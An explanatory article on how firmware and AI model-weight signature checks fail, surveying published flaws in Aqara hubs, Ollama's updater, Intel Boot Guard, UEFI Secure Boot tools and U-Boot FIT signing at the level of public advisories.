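# Firmware signature failures and the checking of AI model weights

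## How devices check firmware and how AI models are loaded

Firmware is the software stored inside a device that starts it up and controls its hardware. It runs before the operating system, so malware hidden in it can take over a machine before any antivirus program starts. Makers of phones, PCs and smart-home devices therefore sign their firmware digitally, and the devices should refuse to run firmware without a valid signature.

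AI developers have started to sign model weights, much as device makers sign firmware. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in one or more files, and many developers publish them for anyone to download. In April 2025 Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a software library for signing these files, through an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Firmware signing is much older and has a long public record of failures. If signing models is similar enough to signing firmware, that record may help predict where checks on models will fail.

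### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of a file containing only "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of one containing only "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found a practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so anyone who knows the correct hash can check whether they have received the right file.

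It is hard to be sure of the correct hash, because an attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash printed beside it too. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in small embedded devices that compare their software with a simple checksum kept in flash memory. The checksum catches accidental corruption but does not stop an attacker, who can either overwrite the stored value or craft software that matches it.

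A signature solves this with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign the "hello" file, the publisher computes its hash and uses the private key to make a signature over that hash. The recipient computes the hash of the file it receives and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If someone has swapped in the capitalised version, the recipient's hash begins 185f8db3, the signature does not match, and the attacker cannot make a new one without the private key. The recipient still needs a way to get the genuine public key. A valid signature also doesn't show that a program works properly, since a publisher can sign a faulty one.

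Software usually comes as many files. Instead of signing each one, a publisher can sign a manifest, which lists the files and their hashes. The Update Framework, an update system that Asokan and colleagues build on, does this with signed metadata that gives the size and hash of every file. The bytes that a signature protects are called its coverage. The signature does not protect any file that the manifest leaves out.

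### Secure boot, from the chip to the operating system

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next and runs it only if the check passes. The first stage has no earlier stage to check it, so it has to be trusted. Engineers call it the root of trust, and it is usually read-only code and a key fixed in hardware.

The iPhone has a fairly short chain. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the main processor first runs the Boot ROM, code built into the chip at the factory that nobody can change afterwards. The Boot ROM holds Apple's public key and uses it to check iBoot, the bootloader that starts the operating system. iBoot then checks and runs the kernel, the core of the operating system. Phones with an A9 chip or older have one more bootloader between the Boot ROM and iBoot. If a check fails, the phone stops in one of two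 repair modes, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings. The cellular radio and the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, each have their own secure boot.

Android phones can check data that is too big to read in one go. According to Android's documentation, the system is divided into partitions, which are separate regions of storage. The phone loads a small partition whole, computes its hash and compares this with an expected hash that the root of trust has signed, directly or indirectly. For a large partition, it uses a hash tree, in which each block of data has a hash and further hashes combine these into a single root hash for the whole partition. The phone can then check data as it reads it, even long after start-up. If a check fails during start-up, the phone does not start. If one fails later, the phone restarts, shows a warning that it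 is corrupt, and returns an error instead of the damaged data.

A signature check alone may not stop an attacker from putting an old version of Android with a known security hole back on a phone, because the old version's signature can still be valid. To prevent this, Android keeps a record, in storage that reveals tampering, of the newest version installed and refuses anything older.

PCs have to start software from many companies, so they rely on lists of what to trust and what to block. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes how this works under UEFI, the standard for the firmware that starts most PCs. The firmware keeps an allow list and a deny list of certificates (files that hold public keys) and hashes. It checks a program against the deny list first and blocks it if there is a match. Otherwise, the program runs only if it matches the allow list. Adding an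 entry to the deny list is a form of revocation, which means withdrawing trust from something that a vendor had validly signed. Changes to either list must themselves be signed with keys from a higher set.

Checking on a PC starts before the firmware sets up storage and graphics and continues up to the bootloader. The firmware checks the bootloader, which must then check the kernel. A failed check does not always stop the PC from starting. For example, if the firmware blocks the controller for one set of disks, the PC can still start from another. In fast-boot modes, the firmware may skip checking components that it uses often or that have not changed.

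### From publisher to running model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, sometimes with extra information for resuming training. Publishers share checkpoints by uploading them to a hub, a website that stores models. The best-known hub, run by the company Hugging Face, has more than 2.1 million models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). Publishers normally also upload a configuration file, which records details such as the number of layers, and a tokenizer, which defines how to split text into the pieces that the model processes. Some also upload program code.

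The user's computer downloads these files and passes them to a loader, such as PyTorch, Transformers or vLLM, which reads them into memory and runs the model. According to *Loading models*, Hugging Face's guide for Transformers, the loader first reads the configuration and picks the matching architecture, the model's arrangement of layers and mathematical operations, from those included in the library. It builds a model with random weights, then loads the published weights into it, usually on a graphics processor (GPU). Transformers splits checkpoints above 50 GB into several files, called shards, and writes an index that maps each parameter to its shard.

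If the library does not already include the architecture, the repository can supply it. According to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), the configuration file names Python files in the same repository, and Transformers downloads and executes them when the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The guide urges extra care with this option, notes that the hub scans repositories for malware, and advises users to request a specific revision so that the code cannot change between downloads. Both precautions are useful, but neither checks the publisher's signature. The guide's loading sequence has no such step, whereas an iPhone must verify a signature to get past the first stage of start-up.

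How a loader handles a weights file depends heavily on the file's format. Pickle is Python's built-in way of turning objects into bytes and back, and its documentation includes a warning that a malicious file can run code as it loads. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, holds a short text header followed by raw numbers and was designed so that a weights file could not run code. GGUF, from 2023, stores the weights and a description of the model in a single file, often after quantisation, which reduces the number of bits used for each weight.

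How far safetensors has replaced pickle depends on how adoption is measured. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format for distributing models on the hub and says tens of thousands of models use it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that 6.6% of models have adopted it. These claims can both be true, because tens of thousands is a small share of 2.1 million models. New and popular models may well use the safer format while a very large number of older or less popular ones do not.

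Safety depends on the loader's settings as well as the file format. PyTorch's `weights_only` option restricts a pickle file to numbers and a few simple types. With the option off, the file can run any code it contains. Digregorio and colleagues list similar options in other loaders, but they point out that under every weights-only approach the user still needs the code for the model's architecture. If that code comes from a bad source, the danger of running malicious code returns.

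### Three ways a check can fail

A *skipped check* is a verification step that is absent, switched off, or ignored, or that always reports success. Fast-boot modes on PCs skip some checks on purpose to save time, but most skipped checks reported in security advisories are mistakes.

A *misordered check* happens after the device or loader has used the material, or so long before use that the material can change in between. The interval between check and use is the check-to-use gap, which security engineers also call time-of-check to time-of-use. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes such a gap in ordinary model loading. The main processor hashes the weights before they travel to the GPU, which then uses whatever it receives. The paper proposes computing the hash on the GPU instead.

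A *bypassable check* runs at the right time but can accept material that it should reject. The checksum in flash memory is a simple example, since an attacker can adjust the modified software to match the checksum or replace the checksum with one that matches the software. Bypassable checks can be hard to notice from outside because the device reports a successful verification, which is true in the narrow sense that the check ran and passed.

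### How alike are firmware and weights?

The comparison comes partly from the people who built model signing. Google's security team wrote in 2025 that signing models "is inspired by code signing", the established practice of signing programs so that users can identify the producer and detect tampering. The team noted that one group trains a large model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task), and a third builds it into an application. Google wants someone to verify the signature when a model is uploaded to a hub, when it is selected for an application, and before it is trained further. This resembles a boot chain, except that a phone runs its checks automatically, while each of these groups has to decide to run its own.

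In an earlier post, Google made the stronger claim that "models are programs", and asked developers to treat tampering with a model as seriously as malware in ordinary software. It compared training to building a program, with the training data as one of the ingredients. It argued that inspecting the finished model will not reliably show whether someone has planted bad behaviour in it. *Spark ML Model Security*, by the maintainers of Apache Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data, similarly describes loading a model as "fundamentally equivalent to loading and executing code", and extends this to PyTorch and other modern systems.

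Loading a model can run code if the model is an unrestricted pickle file, or if the user has agreed to run Python code from its repository. This does not apply to safetensors files. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of how to load pickle files more safely, treats safetensors as secure after independent audits, because the files encode only weight values and need very few operations to load. *Sign Your Weights*, a July 2026 blog post whose title goes on to call a model "an executable", acknowledges that safetensors and GGUF files contain nothing to execute. It argues for signing them because an attacker can still swap in weights that make the model behave differently, and nobody can review billions of numbers as they would review code.

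Even though model weights are data, loading them can be dangerous if the program that reads them has a flaw. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading by itself. Secure boot covers data as well as code. Android, for example, requires verification of "all executable code and data" in the version that the phone is starting.

Weights also change more often than firmware, and more organisations change them. Spoczynski and Melara argue that this makes ordinary software signing a poor fit, because every round of fine-tuning or quantisation produces new files that need new hashes and signatures, often from a different organisation. Size is also an obstacle, since hashing a 100 GB model on the main processor can take several minutes. It looks like the smaller obstacle, because Spoczynski and Melara propose using hash trees, which Android phones already use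 for large partitions.

The most important difference may be who controls the checker. The Boot ROM in an iPhone cannot be changed, and according to lecture notes from MIT PDOS, a computer systems group, it will not load a bootloader that anyone but Apple has altered. Someone who runs an AI model chooses the loader, sets its options, and can usually edit its source code, so a signature check in the loader is useful only if that person wants it.

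Some device owners have this freedom too. According to Android's *Device state* page, an unlocked phone shows a warning and then starts even if the system lacks a proper signature. Android's *Boot flow* page adds that an owner can install a different root of trust and relock the phone, which then shows a ten-second warning at every start. PC owners can edit their allow and deny lists. The defaults differ greatly, though. According to the NSA, most PCs come with Secure Boot on and need little attention from the organisation that owns them, whereas the Apache Spark maintainers leave it to the end user to verify where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it.

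## Software that installs updates without checking them: Aqara and Ollama

An iPhone checks its software every time it starts. Many other products rely mainly on a check during updates. The device's current software downloads a new version, and a routine called the updater should verify the signature before installing it. If the updater skips this check, it will install whatever it receives. Researchers found this failure in a family of Aqara smart-home devices in 2025 and in Ollama, a popular program for running AI models, in 2026.

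### Aqara's smart-home hubs

Aqara makes hubs that connect a home's sensors, switches and other devices to the internet. In December 2025 MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the main public catalogue of security flaws, published an entry on flaws in how three of these hubs install firmware. The entry, *CVE-2025-65295* (2025), covers the Camera Hub G3 with firmware version 4.1.9_0027, the Hub M2 with 4.3.6_0027 and the Hub M3 with 4.3.6_0025. It lists only these exact versions rather than a range, so others may have the same flaws.

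The Aqara hubs do not validate the signature on new firmware during an update, so an attacker can install a malicious version. They also use outdated cryptographic methods that let an attacker forge a valid signature. A third flaw exposes information from improperly initialised memory.

It is unclear how the first two flaws fit together, because an attacker doesn't need to forge a signature that the hub never checks. MITRE does not explain this, but the flaws may affect different steps of the update. Either way, Aqara would have to fix both. If it added the missing check but kept the old cryptography, attackers could still bypass the check.

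A second entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-65290* (2025), describes a related problem in the same versions of the same hubs. When a hub downloads firmware over an encrypted connection, it does not validate the server's certificate, which would show that it has reached the real server. Someone who can intercept the hub's traffic could send it modified firmware. A working signature check would catch this, because a signature protects the file itself however it arrives, but these hubs lack one.

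CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, scored the signature flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. It judged that an attack would be difficult but could be made over a network, without a password or any action by the owner. In December 2025, CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw. GCVE (2025), a catalogue of such records, includes a statistical forecast from October 2026 of about a 0.2% chance that attackers would use the flaw within 30 days.

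It is unclear whether Aqara has fixed the hubs. The security company Positive Technologies, in *PT-2025-50544 · Aqara · Aqara Hub* (2025), advises owners to install a newer version that contains a fix, but does not name one. VulDB's *Aqara Camera Hub G3/Hub M2/Hub M3 Firmware Update code download*, a December 2025 entry in a commercial catalogue of flaws, lists no known countermeasure and suggests replacing the product. In October 2026, GCVE's version of the record still listed only one reference, the report by the researchers who found the flaws. Aqara may have released a fix that the catalogues have not recorded. But an owner who looks up the flaw will not learn which version is safe, and any fix delivered as an ordinary update has to go through the same faulty process.

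### Ollama's Windows updater

Ollama is a free, open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. People often choose it to keep their data on their own machine, and many coding assistants can use it to run models. The Windows version starts when the user logs in and looks for updates in the background.

Ollama has a routine for verifying updates before it installs them. On Windows, this routine returned success whatever the update contained, according to CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national team for responding to computer security incidents. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-42248. Ollama for Windows also installs updates silently by default, so a user might never learn of a malicious one.

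This kind of skipped check is easy to miss in tests that use only genuine updates, because the updater calls the routine at the right moment, gets a result, and installs the update normally. The security firm Striga, which found the flaw while auditing Ollama's code, says the macOS version does check signatures properly. The Windows routine looks like a placeholder that nobody filled in, but Ollama's maintainers do not seem to have explained it.

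Striga found a companion flaw, CVE-2026-42249, in the same updater. Ollama used text from the server's reply to decide where on the disk to save an update, without checking that text. An attacker who controlled the reply could place a program outside the intended folder, including in the Windows Startup folder. According to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, the first flaw made this one worse because the updater deleted unsigned files only when verification failed, and verification never failed. The missing signature check alone let an attacker run code through the normal update process, and the companion flaw let that code run again at every login.

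To use either flaw, an attacker has to control the reply that Ollama receives when it asks for an update. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (2026), by Hartmann, a co-founder of the security company Mondoo, describes this as well within reach on hotel, conference or shared office Wi-Fi. Striga's co-founder Bartłomiej Dmitruk described more difficult routes to Help Net Security: breaking into Ollama's update servers, changing settings on the victim's computer, or intercepting the connection with a forged certificate. His account suggests that being on the same Wi-Fi network would not usually be enough, because the encrypted connection still gave some protection. Ollama's users were better off than Aqara's in this respect. However, encryption does not help if someone has taken over the update server, which is one of the main reasons to sign updates.

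Striga reported both flaws on 27 January 2026. According to Dmitruk, nobody replied from Ollama's official address for security reports, and one maintainer, contacted at a personal address, acknowledged the message but sent nothing further. After five weeks CERT Polska took over coordination. It also got no details from the maintainers, and published its advisory on 29 April, when there was still no fix.

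The advisory confirms the flaws in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 and warns that versions CERT Polska had not tested might have them too. Striga examined the source code of every release from 0.12.10, which introduced a rewritten desktop program, to 0.22.0 and found the faulty functions unchanged. Reading the code is good evidence here because a function that does nothing but return success is easy to recognise. Hartmann extends the range to 0.23.2, released on 7 May.

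The maintainers added a fix to Ollama's main source code on 11 May, fifteen weeks after Striga's report and twelve days after the advisory. The Windows routine now uses Windows to verify the installer's signature, then checks that the signer is Ollama Inc. Many companies can validly sign Windows programs, so without the second check, a program signed by an unrelated company could bypass the verification. The fix also stops the server's reply from moving a file out of the update folder.

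Ollama released the fix in version 0.23.3, according to the release notes copied in *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*. The entry reads "app: harden update flows" and does not mention the two serious security holes it closes. Ollama has released many versions since, and was testing 0.40.17 by 20 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). Anyone who keeps the program up to date should therefore have the fix.

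People with older copies may be harder to reach. Before the fix came out, Dmitruk and Hartmann advised users to turn off automatic downloads, and anyone who did so and forgot could still have the faulty updater. Public records may also mislead them. In July 2026, OSV's *Missing Signature Verification for Updates in Ollama* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, still listed 0.17.5 as the last affected version and gave no fixed one. A company that checked its computers against this entry would wrongly conclude that 0.22.0 was safe.

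### How Ollama checks model files

The updater flaws endanger the Ollama program, and an attacker who exploits them can run code with all the access that the user has. If Ollama fails to check a model file, the program may be genuine, but the user could be running a different model from the one they asked for. Only this second kind of failure bears directly on whether signed weights will have the same problems as signed firmware. The updater matters indirectly, because the program that loads the weights would also check them, and a malicious loader could skip the check.

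Ollama identifies the parts of a model by the SHA-256 digests in its manifest, and uses each digest to determine where to store that part on disk. For example, it would store a file containing only "hello" under a name that includes the digest beginning 2cf24dba. When a user updates a model, Ollama downloads only what has changed, according to its own guide on the Go documentation site pkg.go.dev.

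Naming files by digest also makes them easy to verify, since a program can hash the contents at any time and compare the result with the name. Until it does, the name is no guarantee of what the file contains. A digest also cannot show who made a model, because whoever writes the manifest chooses the digests in it. Ollama does not support OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), an open format that would tie the digests to a publisher's signature.

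Ollama uses the digest to determine which file to open, so it also has to check that what it receives is a digest. Versions before 0.1.34 did not check the format, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-37032* (2024). They mishandled text that was too short or too long, and text that began with the characters for moving up to the parent folder, which could lead Ollama to a file outside its model store. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Version 0.1.34 fixed it by 2024, but a report from 2026 describes a very similar flaw in a newer part of the program.

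The VulDB report *Ollama v0.20.2 Information Disclosure*, which a user of that catalogue submitted on 6 April 2026, concerns the code that Ollama uses to transfer models stored as tensors (arrays of numbers). According to the submitter, this code does not validate digests before turning them into file locations. Before downloading a part, the code looks for an existing file at the location given by the part's digest, and if the file is the expected size, accepts it without hashing it.

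The submitter was mainly concerned with privacy. A malicious manifest could give the location of a private file on the computer instead of a digest. Ollama would accept that file as part of the model and send it to the attacker's server if someone later uploaded the model there. The submitter calls the flaw critical and points out that Ollama requires no password. That rating may be too high for most home users because, as Hartmann notes, only software on the same computer can connect to Ollama by default. But many organisations change this setting so that several people can share one machine.

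This report is probably right about version 0.20.2, but the evidence is much weaker than for the updater flaws, which CERT Polska tested and the maintainers then fixed. The report comes from a single person, who tested version 0.20.2 and supplied working code that read a test file. VulDB accepted the submission on 25 April and lists versions up to 0.20.2 as affected, but that does not necessarily mean anyone else reproduced the result, and the submission includes no confirmation from Ollama. It does name the exact functions at fault, which anyone can look up in the public source code, and the 2024 flaw shows that Ollama's developers had made this kind of mistake before.

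If the report is right, the code skips two checks. It doesn't test the digest's format, as in 2024. It also treats a file's size as evidence of its contents, which is more relevant to weights. The "hello" and "Hello" files, for example, have different digests but are both five bytes long. Similarly, changing a number in an uncompressed weights file normally leaves the file's size unchanged, so comparing sizes can reveal an incomplete download but not an altered model.

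This shortcut is understandable because hashing a large model is slow, and a user who already has most of the files will not want to wait while the program reads them all again. But the code in the report does no alternative check, such as Android's block-by-block checking, when it accepts an existing file.

The report is evidence that a loader can have the correct SHA-256 digest for every part of a model and still accept a file without computing its hash. It covers only one of the ways Ollama transfers models, so it is not evidence that Ollama skips hashing everywhere. It also does not show that anyone can use this shortcut to swap a model's weights, and the submitter does not claim so.

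## PC firmware that checks too early or trusts a writable setting

Many PCs verify their firmware and the programs it starts, unlike Aqara's hubs and Ollama's Windows updater, which accepted new software without verifying it. Researchers have still found ways around the PCs' checks. In 2019 Peter Bosch and Trammell Hudson showed that some Intel PCs verified their firmware and then reread part of it from a chip whose contents could have changed since the check. In three flaws published in 2025 and 2026, Secure Boot's protection instead depended on a stored setting that an operating system administrator could change.

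### Intel Boot Guard and the second reading

Secure Boot relies on the firmware to check the bootloader, so it does not help if someone has replaced the firmware. Intel Boot Guard, which arrived with Intel's fourth-generation Core processors, checks the firmware itself. In *Now You See It*, a talk at a 2019 security conference, Bosch and Hudson explained that Boot Guard's chain of trust starts with read-only code in Intel's Management Engine, a small separate processor. A program that Intel has signed then checks the first part of the PC maker's firmware.

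This check happens so early that the main memory is not working yet, so the processor uses its cache, a small store of fast memory inside the chip. A careful programmer would copy the firmware to a safe place, verify the copy, and run only the copy. According to Bosch's write-up on his site, pbx.sh, Intel's program verifies the firmware in place on the flash chip without first making a separate copy. Reading the firmware leaves a copy in the cache, and the processor then runs that copy. This is safe as long as the processor keeps using the cache.

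The firmware stopped using it too soon:

1. The processor reads the first part of the firmware from the flash chip, which leaves a copy in the cache.
2. Intel's program checks the signature, and the check passes.
3. The firmware runs from the copy in the cache and gets the main memory working.
4. The firmware turns the cache off.
5. The processor goes back to the flash chip for its next instructions, and nothing checks them.

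The check-to-use gap runs from step 2 to step 5. If the flash chip's contents change during that time, the PC runs code that Boot Guard has not checked.

Bosch noticed the problem while trying to use open-source firmware on his own laptop. He recorded the traffic between the processor and the flash chip and saw the processor read the same addresses more than once. He and Hudson, who had found the flaw independently, showed that a device attached to the flash chip could supply different code on a later read. The laptop still started normally, and its TPM, a security chip that records hashes of the software that runs at start-up, showed nothing unusual.

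An attacker has to open the computer to do this. TechCentral.ie's *Intel firmware boot verification bypass enables low-level backdoors* (2019) reports Bosch's estimate that an experienced attacker would need 15 to 20 minutes to replace the chip. The flaw therefore mainly endangers people with valuable information who might leave a laptop in a hotel room, or whose new computer someone could intercept during delivery.

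The mistake was in EDK II, the reference code that many companies base their firmware on, and Intel accepted that it affected every implementation of Boot Guard. TianoCore, the project that maintains this code, rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10 in its advisory *BootGuard TOCTOU*, and Ubuntu rates it at 6.8 in *CVE-2019-11098* (2021).

Intel's fix makes the firmware copy its code and data to main memory and use only that copy from then on. The firmware also marks the original area of flash as absent, so any later attempt to read it causes an error. The original protection failed silently, but now, if a programmer overlooks a read from flash, the PC reports a fault instead of running unchecked code.

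The researchers told Intel about the flaw in January 2019, and TechCentral.ie reported that May that patches were available. But Intel kept them in a separate copy of the code for further testing, and they reached the main version only in the summer of 2020. Jiang, in *Add new feature that evacuate temporary to permanent memory*, explains that Intel had to convert all of the firmware's many pointers to addresses in flash. The changes touched 32 files. Intel still missed a table that the processor was reading from flash, which Jiang (2021) corrects in *UefiCpuPkg*.

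Intel also left the fix off by default, as Jiang notes in *MdeModulePkg*. In *Update the Boot Guard TOCTOU wiki page*, Wang (2020) approved instructions for PC makers to turn it on whenever they use Boot Guard. A maker that adopted the new code but overlooked this setting could still sell PCs with the old flaw. Each maker also had to build the fix into the firmware for its own models, and owners had to install it.

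### Insyde's stored certificate

Insyde supplies its InsydeH2O firmware to a number of PC makers. The firmware had a flaw (CVE-2025-4275) in how it decides whose signatures to accept. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, made it public in June 2025 in *A vulnerability in Insyde H2O UEFI application allows for digital certificate injection* (2025).

InsydeH2O firmware checks the signatures on firmware updates and on some of the PC maker's own tools. One part of the firmware loads the certificate that a signature has to match, then passes it to the part that checks the signature. It passes the certificate in a UEFI variable, which is a small named setting that the firmware stores.

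According to Nikolaj Schlej, the independent researcher who found the flaw, Insyde's developers meant this variable to be temporary and set by the firmware itself. But the checking code looked the variable up by name, so it would also accept a permanent variable with the same name that someone had stored earlier from the operating system. An attacker could store their own certificate this way, and the firmware would then accept programs the attacker had signed.

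The signature check correctly confirmed that the program matched the certificate, but it used the wrong certificate. A recipient of signed software needs a reliable way to get the genuine public key, and this firmware took the key from a place that other software could write to.

An attacker needs considerable control over the operating system to change the variable. Secure Boot should limit the damage even then, because otherwise the attacker could plant malicious code that survives a reinstall of Windows.

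Sources disagree about how much access the attack requires and how difficult it is. Insyde scored the flaw 7.8 out of 10, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-4275* (2025), on the assumption that an attack is difficult but needs only limited privileges. Schlej describes an attack that needs administrator access but is then trivial. His account is probably more accurate, because it describes a working demonstration. In June 2025 CISA had no record of anyone exploiting the flaw.

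The flaw affects versions 5.2 to 5.7 of InsydeH2O's core code, and Insyde has released a fix for each. PC owners have to get the fix from the company that made their computer, and it is hard to tell which companies need to provide one. CERT/CC's list, last revised in October 2025, shows only Insyde and Fsas Technologies as affected. Fsas reported that the flaw affects Fujitsu PCs. AMI, which makes competing firmware, and ASUS said their products were safe. Microsoft said it had used this firmware only in the original Surface Go, which it no longer supports. CERT/CC had no statement from Acer, Dell, HP or Lenovo.

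### A signed program that disabled later checks

CERT/CC published a second flaw, VU#806555, on the same day. *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025) concerns DTBios and BiosFlashShell, two firmware tools from the computer maker DT Research. Microsoft had signed both tools, and most PCs accept this signature because many versions of Linux rely on the same Microsoft certificate to start when Secure Boot is on.

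The tools read a UEFI variable and treated its value as a memory address to write to, without checking that the address was sensible. Anyone who could set the variable could therefore choose which part of memory a tool would overwrite. Binarly, the security company that found the flaw, showed in *UEFI Secure Boot bypass* that an attacker could use it to disconnect the routine that enforces Secure Boot. The firmware would still treat Secure Boot as on, but it would run unsigned programs.

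Secure Boot correctly accepted the tool, because the signature was valid and nobody had altered the file. But once the tool was running, it could write to the memory that Secure Boot depended on to check the next program.

Binarly scored the flaw 8.2 out of 10. An attacker needs administrator access to the operating system but not physical access to the computer, and can supply a copy of the tool. CERT/CC warns that the attack works on any PC that follows the UEFI standard. That seems too broad, because Binarly points out that the PC must trust Microsoft's certificate, that some firmware locks the variable so the operating system cannot change it, and that on some hardware the tool freezes before doing any harm.

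DT Research's own computers are among the protected ones, because their Insyde firmware locks the variable. The company wrote its tools only for these computers, but Microsoft's signature meant that almost all other computers would accept them too. Binarly told SecurityWeek that the company's mistake had exposed the rest of the industry.

Binarly found a single version of DTBios, which had been on a public file-scanning site since November 2024. Microsoft then looked for others, and in June 2025 it revoked 14 programs, all versions of the two tools, by adding their hashes to the deny list. CERT/CC's list of affected organisations includes GIGABYTE, Microsoft and Red Hat as well as DT Research. Red Hat does not distribute the tools, but its customers still need the new deny list. A PC without the update will still accept the tools, and older boot software has the same problem.

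### The shell that AMI's firmware did not fully remove

A UEFI shell is a command line that runs before the operating system. Technicians use it for diagnosis and repair, and some of its commands can read or change any part of memory. Many PC makers store a copy on the flash chip with the firmware, where it may be able to run without a signature. An attacker who could open the shell would not need a program like DTBios, because the shell's own commands can change the memory that Secure Boot relies on. Many PCs therefore remove the shell from the list of programs they can start when Secure Boot is on.

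AMI's Aptio V firmware did not always remove the UEFI shell from the list completely. CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash can be used to bypass* (2026, VU#718077) credits Stas Lyakhov of the security company Eclypsium with finding the flaw. Someone with administrator access could add extra entries for the shell, and a logic error could make the firmware leave one in place. GIGABYTE's *Security Advisory* (2026) confirms that this could let an attacker open the shell and bypass Secure Boot.

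The flaw affects Aptio V from version 5.0 up to but not including 5.044, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33197* (2026), which rates its severity 8.7 out of 10. This score is not directly comparable with the others in this section because it uses a newer version of the scoring system. By September 2026, GIGABYTE had released new firmware for all the motherboard families it lists. It had tested the fix by trying to create duplicate entries and confirmed that the new firmware removed them all. A test with only the normal, single entry would have missed the original mistake.

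Two other companies reported related problems. Insyde gave its version of the problem a severity score of 8.2 and believes the cause is in TianoCore's shared code. It says most of its customers are safe because they leave the shell out of the part of the firmware that can run without a signature. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-6485* (2026) lists fixed versions for InsydeH2O 5.3 to 5.6.

Cisco scored its own variant 7.1. It affects many UCS servers and products built on them, such as email filters and firewall managers. These servers offered the shell as an ordinary start-up option, so an attacker needed only a valid user account or physical access. Cisco's fix was different: it kept the shell but removed the commands that change memory when Secure Boot is on. In September 2026, Cisco knew of no malicious use, although code demonstrating the flaw was available. It planned to release fixes for some products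 later that month or in October.

CERT/CC's list may be incomplete here too. CERT/CC did not know the status of 16 of the 22 organisations it had contacted, including Dell, HP and Lenovo.

### Two conditions for a reliable check

These four cases suggest that a check must meet two conditions. The bytes it verifies must be the bytes that are used, and the party being checked must not be able to change anything the check relies on.

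Boot Guard broke the first condition. The usual way to meet that condition is to make a copy that nobody else can change, verify it, and use only that copy. *Intel® Boot Guard*, a set of rules for firmware developers, now requires this for data as well as code. Once main memory is working, the firmware may use only the copy there. A model's weights can likewise change after a computer hashes them and before it sends them to a GPU.

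The other three cases broke the second condition. To apply it, a designer first has to decide who counts as the party being checked. On a PC this includes the administrator of the operating system, since malware often gains an administrator's powers. Locking a variable before the operating system starts is a simple solution where possible, and it protected DT Research's computers. But CERT/CC notes that this method is poorly documented and may not be available in the reference code that firmware makers use.

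Some settings also have to stay writable. For example, an operating system needs to be able to add itself to the list of programs that a PC can start, so the firmware has to be safe whatever the list contains. Cisco's fix does this better than removing entries from the list, because a shell that cannot change memory is much less dangerous even if an attacker opens it.

The second condition is hardest to meet for programs that have already passed the check, because they can share memory with the code that checks the next program. Pagani and Vasilenko (2025), of Binarly, examined thousands of firmware images and found that a modern PC typically trusts about 1,500 signed modules, and sometimes more than 4,000. The trusted modules included the vulnerable DT Research tool and 30 UEFI shells. A serious flaw in any one module could defeat Secure Boot.

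## The U-Boot signature that did not cover its own parts list

Three of the PC flaws let an attacker change a setting that the firmware kept outside the signed file. In a flaw made public in March 2026, the unprotected information was inside the signed file. The flaw affected U-Boot, an open-source bootloader that runs on home routers, smart cameras and the controllers that manage servers (Paganini, 2026, *Critical U-Boot Bugs Undermine Secure Boot on Millions of Devices*). It also affected barebox, another open-source bootloader for embedded devices.

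Both bootloaders can verify Linux and the files it needs before starting it. They read a list in the signed file to decide which parts of it to check. The signature did not cover the list, so anyone who could change the file could also change what the bootloaders checked.

### Why the parts need a joint signature

To start Linux, a device usually needs a kernel and a device tree, which describes the hardware to the kernel. It often also needs a ramdisk, a small file system used during start-up. U-Boot can load all of these from a single file in a format called FIT (flattened image tree). The file is organised into nodes, much like folders on a disk. Each node can hold named values, called properties, and other nodes.

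One file can hold parts for several versions of a product, and its configurations specify which parts belong together. For example, one configuration might pair kernel 1 with device tree 1, and another kernel 2 with device tree 2.

According to U-Boot's documentation, signing each part separately is not enough because an attacker could add a third configuration that pairs kernel 1 with device tree 2. Both parts would have valid signatures, even though the maker never meant them to run together. The documentation calls this a mix-and-match attack and describes its benefit to an attacker as "debatable". An attacker could also put a signed part from an old file into a newer one.

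To prevent mixing, the maker can sign the whole configuration:

1. A program called mkimage hashes each part and stores the hash with it.
2. mkimage signs the configuration together with the names and hashes of the parts it uses.
3. mkimage adds a property called `hashed-nodes`, which lists the nodes that the signature covers.
4. When the device starts, U-Boot reads `hashed-nodes`, hashes the nodes on the list and checks the signature.
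5. U-Boot hashes each part and compares the result with the signed hash.

A signed configuration is therefore a kind of manifest. The flaw was in step 4.

### What the signature left out

U-Boot's developers propose changes, called patches, on a public mailing list. Rini (2026), in *[PATCH] FIT*, described two gaps. The signature did not cover the `hashed-nodes` list, so an attacker could edit it. The signature also covered only each node's name and not its path, or full location in the file. Two nodes in different places can share a name, just as two files in different folders can.

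The table shows what the signature protected in a file that the maker had signed correctly.

| Information in the file | Did the signature cover it? |
|---|---|
| The configuration, which names the parts to use | Yes |
| The name and stored hash of each part | Yes |
| The contents of each part | Indirectly, through the stored hash |
| The path of each part | No |
| `hashed-nodes`, the list of what to check | No |
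| The choice of default configuration | No |

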